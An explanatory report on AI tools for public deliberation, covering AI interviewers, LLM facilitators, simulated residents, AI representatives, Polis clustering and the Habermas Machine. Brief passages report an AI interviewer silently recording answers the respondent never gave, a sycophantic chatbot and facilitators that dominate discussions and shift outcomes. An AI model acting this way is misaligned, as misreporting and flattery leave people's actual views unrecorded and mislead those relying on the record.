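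A spoken interview with an AI lets people explain themselves without writing, and the interviewer can ask what they mean. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) compared AI-led interviews with a standard survey. The interviews brought out considerations and lines of reasoning that an extensive set of fixed questions had missed. Respondents knew they were dealing with an AI and still rated it above the midpoint for friendliness, clarity and impartiality. Typed and spoken interviews produced different styles of answer, so a council that uses both could mistake a difference in format for a difference in opinion. *AI and Collective Decisions* describes an MIT system that uses AI interviews to collect the personal experiences behind people's views.

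The software can also misrecord what people tell it. In the first round of a trial reported in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), the AI interviewer sometimes accepted an ambiguous answer and chose which preset option to record. The respondent's actual view can then be missing from the record before any summarising begins, and the respondent has no way of noticing. Respondents in the second round found the interviewer more natural and better at understanding them, and the technology has improved since. A simple safeguard is for the interviewer to read back what it has recorded.

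People differ in whether they like being interviewed by an AI. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), some of the 66 participants felt less judged than they might have with a human interviewer, while others complained of generic questions and an unnatural voice. When asked to compare the two, 28 chose the midpoint, 25 leaned towards a human interviewer and 13 towards the AI. These opinions come only from people who took part in the interview. *Mic Drop or Data Flop* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, left open the question of whether people who strongly dislike AI refuse such interviews.

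### Feeling heard by a machine

An AI can also reply to each comment, even when a council receives ten thousand and doesn't have the staff to answer them all. Research on whether such replies make people feel heard began with personal troubles rather than public consultations. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that people felt more heard after AI-written replies than after human ones, but felt less heard when they believed the reply came from an AI. According to the summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, AI and human replies did about equally well in that study when the researchers labelled every reply accurately.

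Later work has confirmed that people respond well to AI replies, but findings differ on whether it matters if replies are labelled as AI or human. In one experiment in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, every reply came from an AI, and people thought those labelled as human were more empathetic. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated AI-written relationship advice higher than human advice whatever the label. However, 31% of participants failed a recall check, and the researchers concede that the labels may have been too easy to overlook. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support for victims of verbal harassment, people felt much more heard after AI replies (average score 5.43) than after replies from human experts (4.15).

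People may still prefer a human listener when they have a choice, as the title of *People choose to receive human empathy* indicates. This makes sense if they want someone's attention as well as a well-written reply. A resident who complains to the council wants the council's attention in particular, and may also want it to act, for example by installing a bench.

In a three-week experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who used a flattering chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, but they felt no more understood by other people than users of a neutral chatbot did. If consultations work the same way, the pensioner could feel heard by the AI interviewer but not by the council. Surveys should therefore ask separately whether participants feel heard by each.

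### Group discussion with an AI facilitator

Group discussion lets residents answer each other, which the other methods don't. A driver can learn why a wheelchair user needs to be dropped off at the door, and the two might find an arrangement neither had thought of. But discussion takes more time, everyone has to be present at once, and confident speakers can dominate. An AI facilitator is supposed to help with the last problem.

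Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested this with 675 people in groups of three. In each of three rounds, each member split a budget among three charities, discussed it with the group by text for five minutes, and then split it again. The money was real, and groups that agreed more had more say over where it went. Each group had one round without a facilitator, one with an LLM that mainly summarised, and one with an LLM that watched for common failings, such as agreement without reasons, and asked questions when it found them.

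| | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Questioning facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I felt heard and understood" (average out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from the three participants per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in messages (variance within the group) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Change in the share for the Global Fund for Women | baseline | −3.8 percentage points | −5.5 percentage points |

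The facilitators did not make people feel more heard. Ratings were 4.5 out of 5, which left little room for improvement, and a difference of 0.1 is too small to suggest harm. The facilitators also did not clearly increase agreement or make participation more equal. Yet participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". When people compare rounds, they may remember the facilitator mentioning each person's point as a visible sign of fairness, even if they already felt heard without it.

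The facilitators changed where some of the money went. After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators gave participants' proposed splits, including unusual ones, more weight by repeating them. This could help a minority position that the group would otherwise have ignored, but it also lets the software influence which suggestions get more attention. The explanation is tentative, and the largest shift came from the questioning facilitator, whose main job was not to summarise.

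In a companion study with 204 people, one AI facilitator wrote an average of 539 words per discussion, while its three participants together wrote 116. Participants still preferred it to a facilitator that wrote less. A council that chooses its facilitator by user ratings alone could end up with one that writes most of the discussion.

The people in these groups were strangers who mostly agreed, and the study had no human facilitator for comparison. A facilitator would have more to do in a dispute between traders and cyclists over the same street, and might have more opportunity to help. The council has little reason to expect that adding an AI to a short, friendly discussion will make residents feel more heard.

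### Simulating the people who aren't there

Organisers may want to use simulated people to fill gaps left by recruitment. Fulay and Roy built a tool for this purpose and tried it in the student assembly. In a one-hour session, delegates split into four small groups to draft questions for a panel of experts. The tool transcribed their conversation, and an LLM then invented three people whom the decisions might affect but whose perspectives were missing. Each had a biography, an income and a political leaning. Delegates chose one character, read what that person might object to, and could ask for a question from that point of view.

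Delegates strongly agreed that the tool sparked discussion of missing perspectives. In response to one invented character, a small business owner called Tony, a delegate remarked that he did care about climate change but could not afford to act on it. Two of the questions that groups proposed for the experts, about affordability and local businesses, were clearly variations on the tool's questions. Groups did not propose most of the tool's questions, and delegates found some of them generic or redundant. Delegates also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them about sustainability, but they had been in other discussions all day and there was no control group.

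Fulay and Roy did not ask any real business owners or university staff whether the characters represented their views. One delegate warned that the tool could "actually stifle diverse voices" by serving as a poor substitute for inviting them. A more basic limit is that simulation is best at supplying views that are already well documented, while recruiters most need to find views that are not. An LLM can produce what business owners commonly worry about because it was trained on a great deal of text about them. It could not have produced the warning to the town council that the planned barrier would block the way to the clinic, since only someone who uses that route would know.

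Simulations based on data about real people have a related weakness. Gudiño-Rosero gave LLMs additional training on some of the Brazilian participants' choices, then had them predict other participants' choices from details such as age, sex, education, location and politics. The best model was right about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were less accurate for conservatives than for liberals, and for people without a college education than for those with one. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might do better. But even a better model, if given only people's profiles, can't distinguish between people with the same profile, so it misses minority views within a demographic group.

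The predictions were more useful for the group as a whole. Gudiño-Rosero found that the preferences of a random 5% of participants matched those of all 267 with an R² of about 30%, which rose to about 75% after adding an LLM's predictions for some of the others. A council might reasonably use this method to estimate overall support for a proposal from a small sample, but it would be a poor way to learn what unusual residents think.

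### AI representatives

Each AI agent on the Habermolt platform works for a real person who chose to have one. The agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the answers. It can then join deliberations on its own, write an opinion for the user and rank possible group statements. If users instead direct it to a particular deliberation, it first interviews them about that topic. Users can read and correct anything it submits.

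Its makers checked whether the agents' opinions were as varied as those that followed an interview on the topic. A standard way to compare texts is to turn each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is then

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. According to *Habermolt*, opinions in the same deliberation had an average similarity of 0.745 when agents wrote them from memory and 0.649 when they followed a topic interview. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Agents that knew more about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. This suggests that the model's own habits were replacing the users' views, although there were only 33 opinions from topic interviews and the people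 who sat through one may have had more distinctive views to begin with.

Users could have corrected these opinions, but only 8 of the 91 people whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, and some may never have looked. Users have more to check as their agents do more for them. Correcting an agent's memory also affects only future opinions, so users have to find and fix earlier ones themselves.

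The quality of the final statement is also uncertain. Habermolt's makers compared ten ways of writing one, using two AI judges to decide whether the result fitted each user's profile. Habermolt's own method did well on this measure but produced vague statements, which scored 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. An LLM told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. But the judges disagreed about whether this specific version represented people better than a plain baseline. One found that it did in 26% of clear verdicts, and the other in 87%. Users themselves would have to say which version represents them better.

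The paper also describes Jarrett and colleagues' formal standard for a faithful representative, which is that an agent should lead the group to the same outcome as the person would have by taking part. This is a sensible test of influence, but it can miss a failure of coverage. If an agent wrongly tells the council that one of the thirty market-day residents wants the street closed all week, the majority's decision will probably be the same, so the agent will pass even though the resident's view is missing from the record.

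The strongest argument for AI representatives is that people would often have no say without them. A nurse who works nights may prefer an imperfect agent to no representation, and people already accept elected representatives who know far less about them. But voters choose those representatives and can remove them. An agent can represent someone in a similar sense if that person has authorised it, can see what it submits and actually corrects it. Habermolt's users authorise their agents and can see what they submit, but mostly don't correct them.

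Tony meets none of them. The character influenced the students' questions, but no real person felt represented or had a view recorded. If the council's software invents a worried shopkeeper, that is a reason for the council to visit the shops on the market street before its next meeting.

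## Mapping votes so that small groups stay visible

If the town council lets residents vote on one another's statements, it will soon have thousands of votes to interpret. Listing just the statements with the most support can leave out the views of nearly half the town. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, so every statement on the list comes from the first set.

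Polis is designed to avoid this. It sorts participants who vote alike into opinion groups, then looks for statements that all the groups support. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analyses 119 Polis conversations. The users it names include the government of Taiwan and the AI company Anthropic, which used Polis with about 1,000 Americans to draft principles for a language model.

### From votes to a map

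On Polis, a participant sees one short statement at a time and chooses to agree, disagree or pass. Participants can also write their own statements, but they can't reply to anyone else's, which makes it harder to start a quarrel. About ten times as many participants vote as write statements, according to the *FAQ* of The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis. The software analyses the votes, not the wording, so it works the same way in every language.

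*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains how the software turns these votes into a map. The software starts with a *vote matrix*, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. The software generally drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, because it has too little information to place them.

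Most of the table is empty because few people vote on everything. Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. If 60 people agree, 20 disagree and 20 pass, the average is 0.4, and everyone who didn't vote on the statement gets 0.4. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects that this attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. The filled-in values affect where people appear on the map, although Polis does not count them as votes when it reports support for a statement. They also pull people who voted on very little towards the middle. To compensate, the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by

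√(number of statements / number the person voted on)

so someone who voted on 25 statements out of 100 moves twice as far out. Small and colleagues call this correction "somewhat ad hoc".

A row of 100 votes is a point in a space with 100 dimensions, which is too many to plot. *Principal component analysis* reduces the space to two dimensions. It finds the direction in which participants' votes differ most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining difference. If residents who want the market street closed also tend to want benches and oppose parking, one axis can capture much of the difference in votes on all three.

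The last step is *k-means clustering*, which sorts the points into k groups. The algorithm places k centres on the map, then repeatedly assigns each person to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average position of its members, until the groups stop changing. Polis tries this with two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that gives the best-separated groups. It then lists the statements that each group's members are much more likely than other people to support or reject.

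In 2015, a Taiwanese consultation used Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber. Among nearly 2,000 participants, the software found one group in favour of Uber and one against. They disagreed about whether taxi drivers had bad manners, but both groups broadly agreed that the quality of taxis was uneven and that Uber drivers should be required to have liability insurance. A reader of the map could see each side's complaints and what the two sides had in common, whichever side was larger.

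### The group-informed consensus score

Polis can also rank statements by how well they do across all the groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula, which multiplies the groups' agreement rates:

score = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ

P = (agree votes in the group + 1) / (all votes in the group + 2)

The added 1 and 2 smooth the rate when there are few votes. A group that hasn't voted on a statement gets a rate of one half, and a group whose only vote is in favour gets two thirds instead of 100%.

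Suppose 100 residents form a group of 80 and a group of 20, and everyone votes on two statements. Statement A is "Close the street to all vehicles", and statement B is "Close the street but let disabled people be dropped off".

| | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the group of 80 | 90% (72 people) | 65% (52 people) |
| Agreement in the group of 20 | 20% (4 people) | 60% (12 people) |
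| Agreement overall | 76% | 64% |
| Product of the two rates | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Product after smoothing | 0.20 | 0.38 |

A has more overall support, but B has a much higher product because most people in both groups can accept it. One extra agreement in the smaller group raises B's score about four times as much as one in the larger group. The Computational Democracy Project intends this effect and explains that even one small group united against a statement can keep it from scoring highly.

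Someone in the larger group might reasonably ask why 20 people should be able to hold back 80. This is fairly easy to answer when the mandate is advisory, because the score only draws the council's attention to likely compromises. Under a binding mandate, the score would give a veto to a group that exists only because an algorithm drew it. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, use the term "bridging hypothesis" for the underlying assumption that a statement is representative if otherwise dissimilar people endorse it. They present this as a design choice about what representation means and warn against using such tools to make binding decisions.

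### Minorities that don't form a group

The score protects opinion groups, so a minority position benefits only if the software puts the people who hold it in a group of their own. Suppose the thirty residents who want the street closed only on market days end up in a group of 400 that mostly favours closing it all week. If all thirty reject the all-week closure and the other 370 accept it, the group's agreement rate is still about 92%. If the software had put the thirty in a separate group, the same votes would have given that group a smoothed rate of 1/32, or about 3%, and the statement supporting all-week closure would have fallen to near the bottom of the ranking.

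The software is unlikely to give them their own group. Of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a reported group count, 85 had only two groups, and Polis never looks for more than five. It also draws the groups from the two-dimensional map, which omits most of the differences between people. In the Uber conversation, the two axes captured 22% and 6.2% of the variation in votes, leaving out about 72%. If residents differ from their neighbours on one or two statements, the map probably won't show it. It probably also won't show that wheelchair users who disagree with each other about cars all need to be dropped off at the door.

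Grossi raises a related problem with k-means. It minimises the total squared distance between people and the centres of their groups, which can leave some people far from the centre of their own group. Computer scientists have developed fairer clustering methods, but Grossi treats it as an open question what a fair grouping would be in a public deliberation.

Even a sizeable group may be missing partly because of the order in which votes arrived, since Polis adjusts its previous result as new votes come in rather than starting again. When Gelauff recomputed the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations and rose in 33 of those. Gelauff argues only that the reported grouping isn't the only reasonable reading of the votes, not that the new groupings are more correct. The council should therefore rerun the analysis after voting closes and see which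 small groups appear under different settings.

The council could also ask residents to respond to factual statements such as "I have a stall on the market" or "I use a wheelchair", which Polis supports. It could then calculate traders' agreement rate directly, wherever they fall on the map. This works only for groups the council has thought of in advance.

### Easy agreement

The larger group's votes can also push the smaller group's priorities down the consensus ranking. Suppose 95% of the group of 20 want a drop-off point outside the clinic, but only 30% of the group of 80 agree. Multiplying the two gives a consensus score of 0.29. "The street should be kept clean", with 95% support in both groups, scores 0.90. A councillor who reads down the ranking will see the statement about clean streets long before the one the smaller group cares about most. The drop-off point may still appear in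 the list of statements that distinguish the smaller group, so the council should read that list as well.

Polis doesn't measure how much a statement matters to voters, so an agreement counts the same whether it concerns litter or access to a doctor. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that a meaningful consensus should combine high approval with salience (how important the issue is to the discussion). Small and colleagues planned to let participants mark a statement as important to them. This would help, but a council would still have to decide how much extra weight to give strong feelings.

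Agreement is also common on these platforms. Gelauff found that about 82% of statements with at least ten votes, not counting the author's, drew more agreement than disagreement. In a 2025 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, over half the ideas had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them, according to Apolitical, a network for public servants. Participants on Polis can agree with every proposal without choosing between them or considering what they cost. A high consensus score is therefore weak evidence that a town has resolved a conflict.

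### Missing votes

The Bowling Green consultation shows how little a very large exercise can reveal about small groups. Residents voted 1,034,868 times on 3,940 ideas over 33 days, according to WNKY's *What Could BG Be?*, a local television station's report. County News puts the number of participants at 7,890. If all of them had voted on everything, there would have been 7,890 × 3,940 = 31,086,600 votes, so the share of the matrix that they filled is

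1,034,868 / 31,086,600 ≈ 3.3%

This is still an average of 131 votes per person and 263 per idea, which is plenty to estimate what the whole town thinks of most ideas. But if 3% of participants belong to a minority, and votes are spread evenly, only about eight of the 263 votes on an idea come from its members. If six of the eight agree, the minority's smoothed agreement rate is 70%, but if two of those six had disagreed, it would be 50%. A ranking that depends on rates like these will be unreliable for the people it is meant to protect.

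Participants fill more of the vote matrix when the list of statements is shorter. Gelauff compares conversations in which participants could vote on nearly everything with open-ended ones that had many more statements. The median participant voted on 93% of the available statements in the first kind and about 15% in the open-ended kind. Participants spent just under four minutes in both and cast similar numbers of votes, with medians of 33 and 27. People seem to spend a few minutes voting however long the list is. A council that admits every statement will therefore learn about more views but know less about who holds each one. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the conversations may explain part of the gap.

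### Which statements people see

Since nobody sees everything, the software has to choose what to show each person next, which its developers call *comment routing*. Polis picks at random, but gives some statements a higher chance than others. Their priority is

priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−n/5))]²

where a is the smoothed share of voters who agreed, p is the smoothed share who passed, E is how far the statement lies from the centre of the map, and n is its number of votes. The last factor gives new statements a chance. It starts at 9, falls to 3 after ten votes and then approaches 1. The factor with E favours statements that help to separate the groups.

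This formula gives unpopular statements less exposure. If two of the first ten voters agree with a statement and eight disagree, its priority is a ninth of what it would be with the numbers reversed and the same E. A minority position on the town's main dispute may regain some priority through a higher E, but one on a side issue probably won't.

Passes lower a statement's priority even more. Suppose the paramedic writes that the planned barrier would block the way to the clinic. Most residents don't know the route, so eight of the first ten pass and two agree. Another resident proposes more trees, and eight agree while two disagree. With the same E, the statement about trees gets 121 times the priority of the one about the barrier. The formula treats passing as a sign that a statement is unclear or irrelevant, when it may mean only that few people know the answer. The Computational Democracy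 Project's *Comment Routing* acknowledges a debate about whether people also pass on expert opinions because the language is technical. The council should have someone read the statements with many passes, since some may contain useful facts.

Gelauff found that a bug had switched off these priorities from March 2025 to July 2026, giving every statement an equal chance of being shown. The Bowling Green vote closed on 17 March 2025, so the bug may have affected its last days. Researchers could compare conversations from before and during that period to see how much routing changes the results. The bug also shows how easily a change in which statements participants see can go unnoticed for more than a year.

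### Moderation

Organisers decide which submitted statements participants can vote on. Under strict moderation, participants see a new statement only after an organiser approves it. Otherwise it appears immediately, and an organiser can remove it later. About half of the conversations in Gelauff's study used the strict setting.

Across the whole study, organisers rejected around 45% of participants' statements. A few very large conversations account for much of this, and the median rejection rate was 14% in conversations with short lists and 30% in open-ended ones. Participants don't learn whether an organiser accepted their statement. A resident can therefore believe that the town is voting on their idea when nobody else will ever see it, and may feel represented without any coverage.

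Some evidence suggests that organisers don't simply delete what they dislike. Gelauff compared rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes with others from the same conversations. The rejected ones drew nine percentage points less agreement, mostly because more people passed on them, not because more people disagreed. This fits with organisers removing unclear or irrelevant statements. However, the comparison can't cover statements rejected before anyone voted, where bias would be hardest to detect. Small and colleagues admit that Polis relies on "benevolent moderators".

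Removing duplicates is a more ordinary risk. Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050* that about a week before the Bowling Green vote closed, residents had submitted about 5,500 statements, of which nearly 3,500 remained after moderation, mainly for redundancy. Duplicates waste votes, but a busy moderator might remove "Close the street on market days" because "Close the street" is already there, and the thirty residents would lose their only chance to show that they disagree with the longer closure. A council could publish each rejected statement beside the one it supposedly repeats, so that its author can object.

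### Getting more from each vote

Collecting votes more cleverly can make up for some of the missing ones. Halpern and colleagues show why it matters which statements the same person votes on. Suppose half the town supports only X, while the other half supports both Y and Z. The council wants to choose two statements so that every resident supports at least one, which means choosing X and either Y or Z. But all three have 50% support, and if each resident votes on only one, the council can't tell which pair to choose. It can learn that Y and Z share the same supporters only if some residents vote on both.

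With hundreds of statements, there are too many combinations to test them all. Halpern and colleagues prove that deciding in advance what to ask each participant can require an impractical number of participants, and propose an *adaptive* method, which uses earlier votes to decide what to ask later participants. They tested it on 13 Polis datasets, using predictions to fill in missing votes so that they could simulate full conversations. They also removed statements with over 60% approval because these made the task too easy. With only 20 votes from each person, the best version met their benchmark for proportional representation in 83% of cases. Picking the most popular statements met it in 62%, even with access to every vote.

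*Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2025) instead aims to choose statements so that as many people as possible support at least one. Its method repeatedly asks random samples of participants about the statements chosen so far and possible additions, then adds the one supported by the most people who don't yet support any chosen statement. With ten times as many statements, this method needs roughly ten times as many votes, whereas a plan fixed in advance could need a hundred times as many. The method also worked well on Polis data when some votes were wrong, as they might be when people get tired.

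Adaptive methods also have drawbacks. Early voters influence what later voters see, and statements that arrive late may not collect enough votes, so Halpern and colleagues suggest a deadline for submissions. A better selection may make people feel more represented. Gelauff describes a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory, the field these methods come from, than by the one from Polis.

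### Adding language models to Polis

In the 2023 paper *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Polis's developers explored using language models to help with facilitation, moderation and summaries. They reported that limits on how much text a model could take in at once significantly affected the quality of the results. These limits are less of a problem with current models. In Bowling Green, an LLM sorted and summarised the ideas only after voting had closed, so it did not affect which statements people saw.

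An LLM could also predict how people would have voted on statements they never saw. Its predictions might be more accurate than filling every gap with the average, but they make Grossi's objection more serious, because a detailed prediction is easier to mistake for a person's real opinion. Grossi also worries that nobody can replicate the computation behind an LLM's output in practice, and would prefer simpler algorithms for important decisions even if they perform somewhat worse. The current version of Polis isn't fully replicable either, since Gelauff could not reproduce its reported groups from the published data.

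Finding duplicate statements seems a safer use of language models. Small and colleagues suggested in 2021 that Polis could show people similar existing statements while they type, so that they can vote on one of those instead of adding another. A language model could find the similar statements, and the person typing would decide whether any of them matches their own. For example, a resident who wants the street closed on market days would decide whether "Close the street" means the same thing.

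## Writing one statement for the whole group

A vote map can only show support for statements that somebody has written. If nobody in the town proposes closing the market street while providing a drop-off point for disabled people, the map won't show that most residents would accept it. The Habermas Machine writes such compromises itself. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it at Google DeepMind and tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). It works like a mediator who hears each side in private and then proposes a text that all of them might accept, without the participants ever talking to each other.

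### From private opinions to a group statement

Suppose five residents use the machine to discuss whether to close the market street. Each spends five minutes writing an opinion, which the others don't see. In the study, these opinions averaged 65 words. An LLM reads all five opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.

A smaller model then predicts how each resident would rank the 16 candidates. For every resident, it gives each statement a score that depends on what that resident wrote. Tessler and colleagues trained it on earlier participants' rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of relating scores to choices:

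probability of preferring A to B = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here a and b are the scores of statements A and B. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

The software then simulates an election with the predicted rankings, using a voting rule called the *Schulze method*. For each pair of statements, it counts how many residents rank one above the other. A statement that beats every other one wins. Sometimes no statement does. For example, seven people might prefer X to Y by 5 to 2, Y to Z by 5 to 2, and Z to X by 4 to 3. The method then compares chains of wins, each as strong as its narrowest win. X beats Z through Y with a strength of 5, while Z beats X with a strength of 4, so X wins.

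Under this rule, very similar statements don't split the vote, which is useful because an LLM asked for 16 statements may write the same idea several times. According to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, the developers also chose the rule because it is hard to manipulate by voting strategically.

The software repeats the procedure to produce several statements, which the residents themselves rank. The Schulze method picks a winner from these rankings. Each resident then writes a private critique of the winner, and the software uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning draft to write revised statements. The residents rank these revisions, then choose between the best first draft and the best revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

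In the explainer's example, five people discussed compulsory voting. The winning first draft proposed that the government raise turnout without compulsion, which none of the five had suggested. Four of them ended up against fining people who don't vote. The fifth stopped contributing partway through and still disagreed at the end. A new idea like this can break a deadlock, but a council that reads only the final statement could mistake an AI-generated idea for something residents had asked for.

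### How participants rated the statements

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. The mediators received training and earned a bonus for each of their statements that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. They also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements, even after the researchers controlled for length (the machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105).

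This is a modest lead over amateurs, and the study doesn't show how the machine would compare with a professional facilitator. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on its speed than on this lead, since it writes a statement in seconds and a person needs several minutes.

Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged statements by the machine and by human mediators. They found the machine's clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective. They saw no significant difference in how well the statements included the minority view or how fairly they summarised the opinions. So the machine's advantage seems to come from writing clearly and expressing the majority's position well, rather than from paying more attention to people who disagree.

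The critique round made a larger difference. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first draft 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran a further experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that never received them. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher. This is good evidence that the critiques influenced the draft in ways the group as a whole liked.

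Participants also seem to have felt represented. In two-thirds of rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues report that participants mostly felt they had affected the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. However, the outcome was a paragraph that no sponsor had promised to act on.

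Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the share of a group on one side of the question minus the share on the other, so a group that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. There was no similar rise in 75 groups whose members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. The human mediators may have had the same effect, at least when the group preferred their statement, so the rise may be due more to the procedure than to AI.

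Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. To check the results on a more representative sample, the researchers and the Sortition Foundation, which recruits citizens' assemblies, brought together 200 people who matched the UK population on characteristics such as age, ethnicity and region. The group met online for an hour a week for three weeks, without hearing from experts. The main results were similar.

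All of this evidence comes from the machine's developers, who had an interest in its success. However, they registered their main analyses in advance and published the data, which makes it harder to report only favourable results.

### What happened to minority opinions

In about 77% of rounds, the group disagreed about the question at the start. Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to estimate how far each statement reflected the smaller side's opinions. They embedded a plain "yes" answer and a plain "no" answer to the question, drew a line between the two, and measured where each opinion and each group statement fell along that line. In simplified form, they then found the weight w that best fits

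statement's position = w × minority's average position + (1 − w) × majority's average position

If the minority's weight, w, is 0, the statement matches the majority's position exactly. The weight was 0.29 in the first drafts, equal to the minority's average share of the group. It rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, probably because people who disliked the first draft said so in their critiques.

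Suppose positions run from 0 ("keep the street open") to 100 ("close it"), with the minority at 20 and the majority at 80. A minority weight of 0.29 puts the statement at about 63. The critique round raises that weight to 0.36, which moves the statement to about 58, closer to the minority but still on the majority's side of the middle.

Positions on the line account for only about 41% of the variation in how strongly participants said they agreed or disagreed. More importantly, a position between yes and no doesn't show people's reasons. A statement could move towards the minority by expressing less support for closing the street, without mentioning the drop-off point or the way to the clinic. The outside raters could judge such omissions, but they saw statements from an experiment with no critique round, so it is unclear whether the revisions include more of what minorities said.

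People's opinions moved in the opposite direction from the text. The side that began as the majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. If people had changed sides at random, minorities would have grown more often, because the majority has more members to lose. Some minority members may have been persuaded by a good argument, and others may have given in after learning they were outnumbered. The researchers found no sign that people moved because they had read more majority-leaning statements, but that finding doesn't distinguish between persuasion and conformity.

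Another risk is that the machine might push many separate groups the same way. In the online assembly, where every group discussed the same nine questions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers tested whether groups moved further towards "yes" when their statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. But their estimate was slightly positive and came from little more than a hundred discussions, so it can't rule out a small effect. Such an effect would matter much more if a national government used one machine for thousands of groups.

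### Equal votes and the choice of rule

Tessler and colleagues call the machine's simulated election fair because every participant's vote has equal weight. How much equal weight protects a minority depends on the rule that combines the votes.

Suppose the machine is choosing between three statements: close the market street all week (M), close it only on market days (C), or keep it open (N). Five residents would rate them from 1 to 7 as follows.

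| | M: close all week | C: close on market days | N: keep open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three residents | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Each of the other two | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Total of the five ratings | 23 | 25 | 17 |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The Schulze method picks M, because the same three residents prefer it to both alternatives. The method uses only rankings, so it does not account for how much each resident would gain or lose. Those three would lose two points each by accepting C, while the other two would gain four. A rule that picks the statement with the highest total rating chooses C, and so does a rule that picks the statement whose lowest rating is highest. All three rules treat the residents equally, so equal votes do not by themselves protect a minority.

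With the Schulze method, protection depends on which candidate statements the LLM writes. C can win if the LLM never writes anything as one-sided as M, and a critique round can help by steering the next drafts towards C. But Tessler and colleagues say in their follow-up that the 2024 machine had no special mechanism for varying the candidates, beyond preventing exact repeats.

There are still good reasons to prefer rankings. Adding up ratings assumes that one person's 5 means the same as another's, which nobody can check. People can also gain by exaggerating their ratings. If the three residents who like M rate C at 1 instead of 5, C's total falls to 13 and M wins. The worst-case rule is even easier to exploit, since one resident can make all three statements tie by rating C at 1. To influence the Habermas Machine's simulated election this way, people would have to exaggerate in their written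 opinions, because the model predicts their preferences from the text.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) uses a formal test of fairness called the *ex-ante core*. The test gives each set of people a share of the decision equal to its share of the group. An outcome fails if some set could use its share to make at least one of its members better off and none worse off. The two residents who want the street open make up two-fifths of the group. With a two-fifths chance of getting N, they would average 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 points each, which is more than the 1 point they get from M, so M fails. C passes because even the larger side would average only 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 points each from its own share, less than the 5 points it gets from C.

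Blair and Larson prove that one way of choosing a statement by lottery always passes this test. Few councils would want to publish a statement drawn at random, so Blair and Larson use the worst-case rule to produce a single text. Their method builds the statement piece by piece. For each participant, an LLM given that person's opinion estimates how likely they would be to write each possible next piece. The software then searches for a text that does as well as possible for the participant it fits worst.

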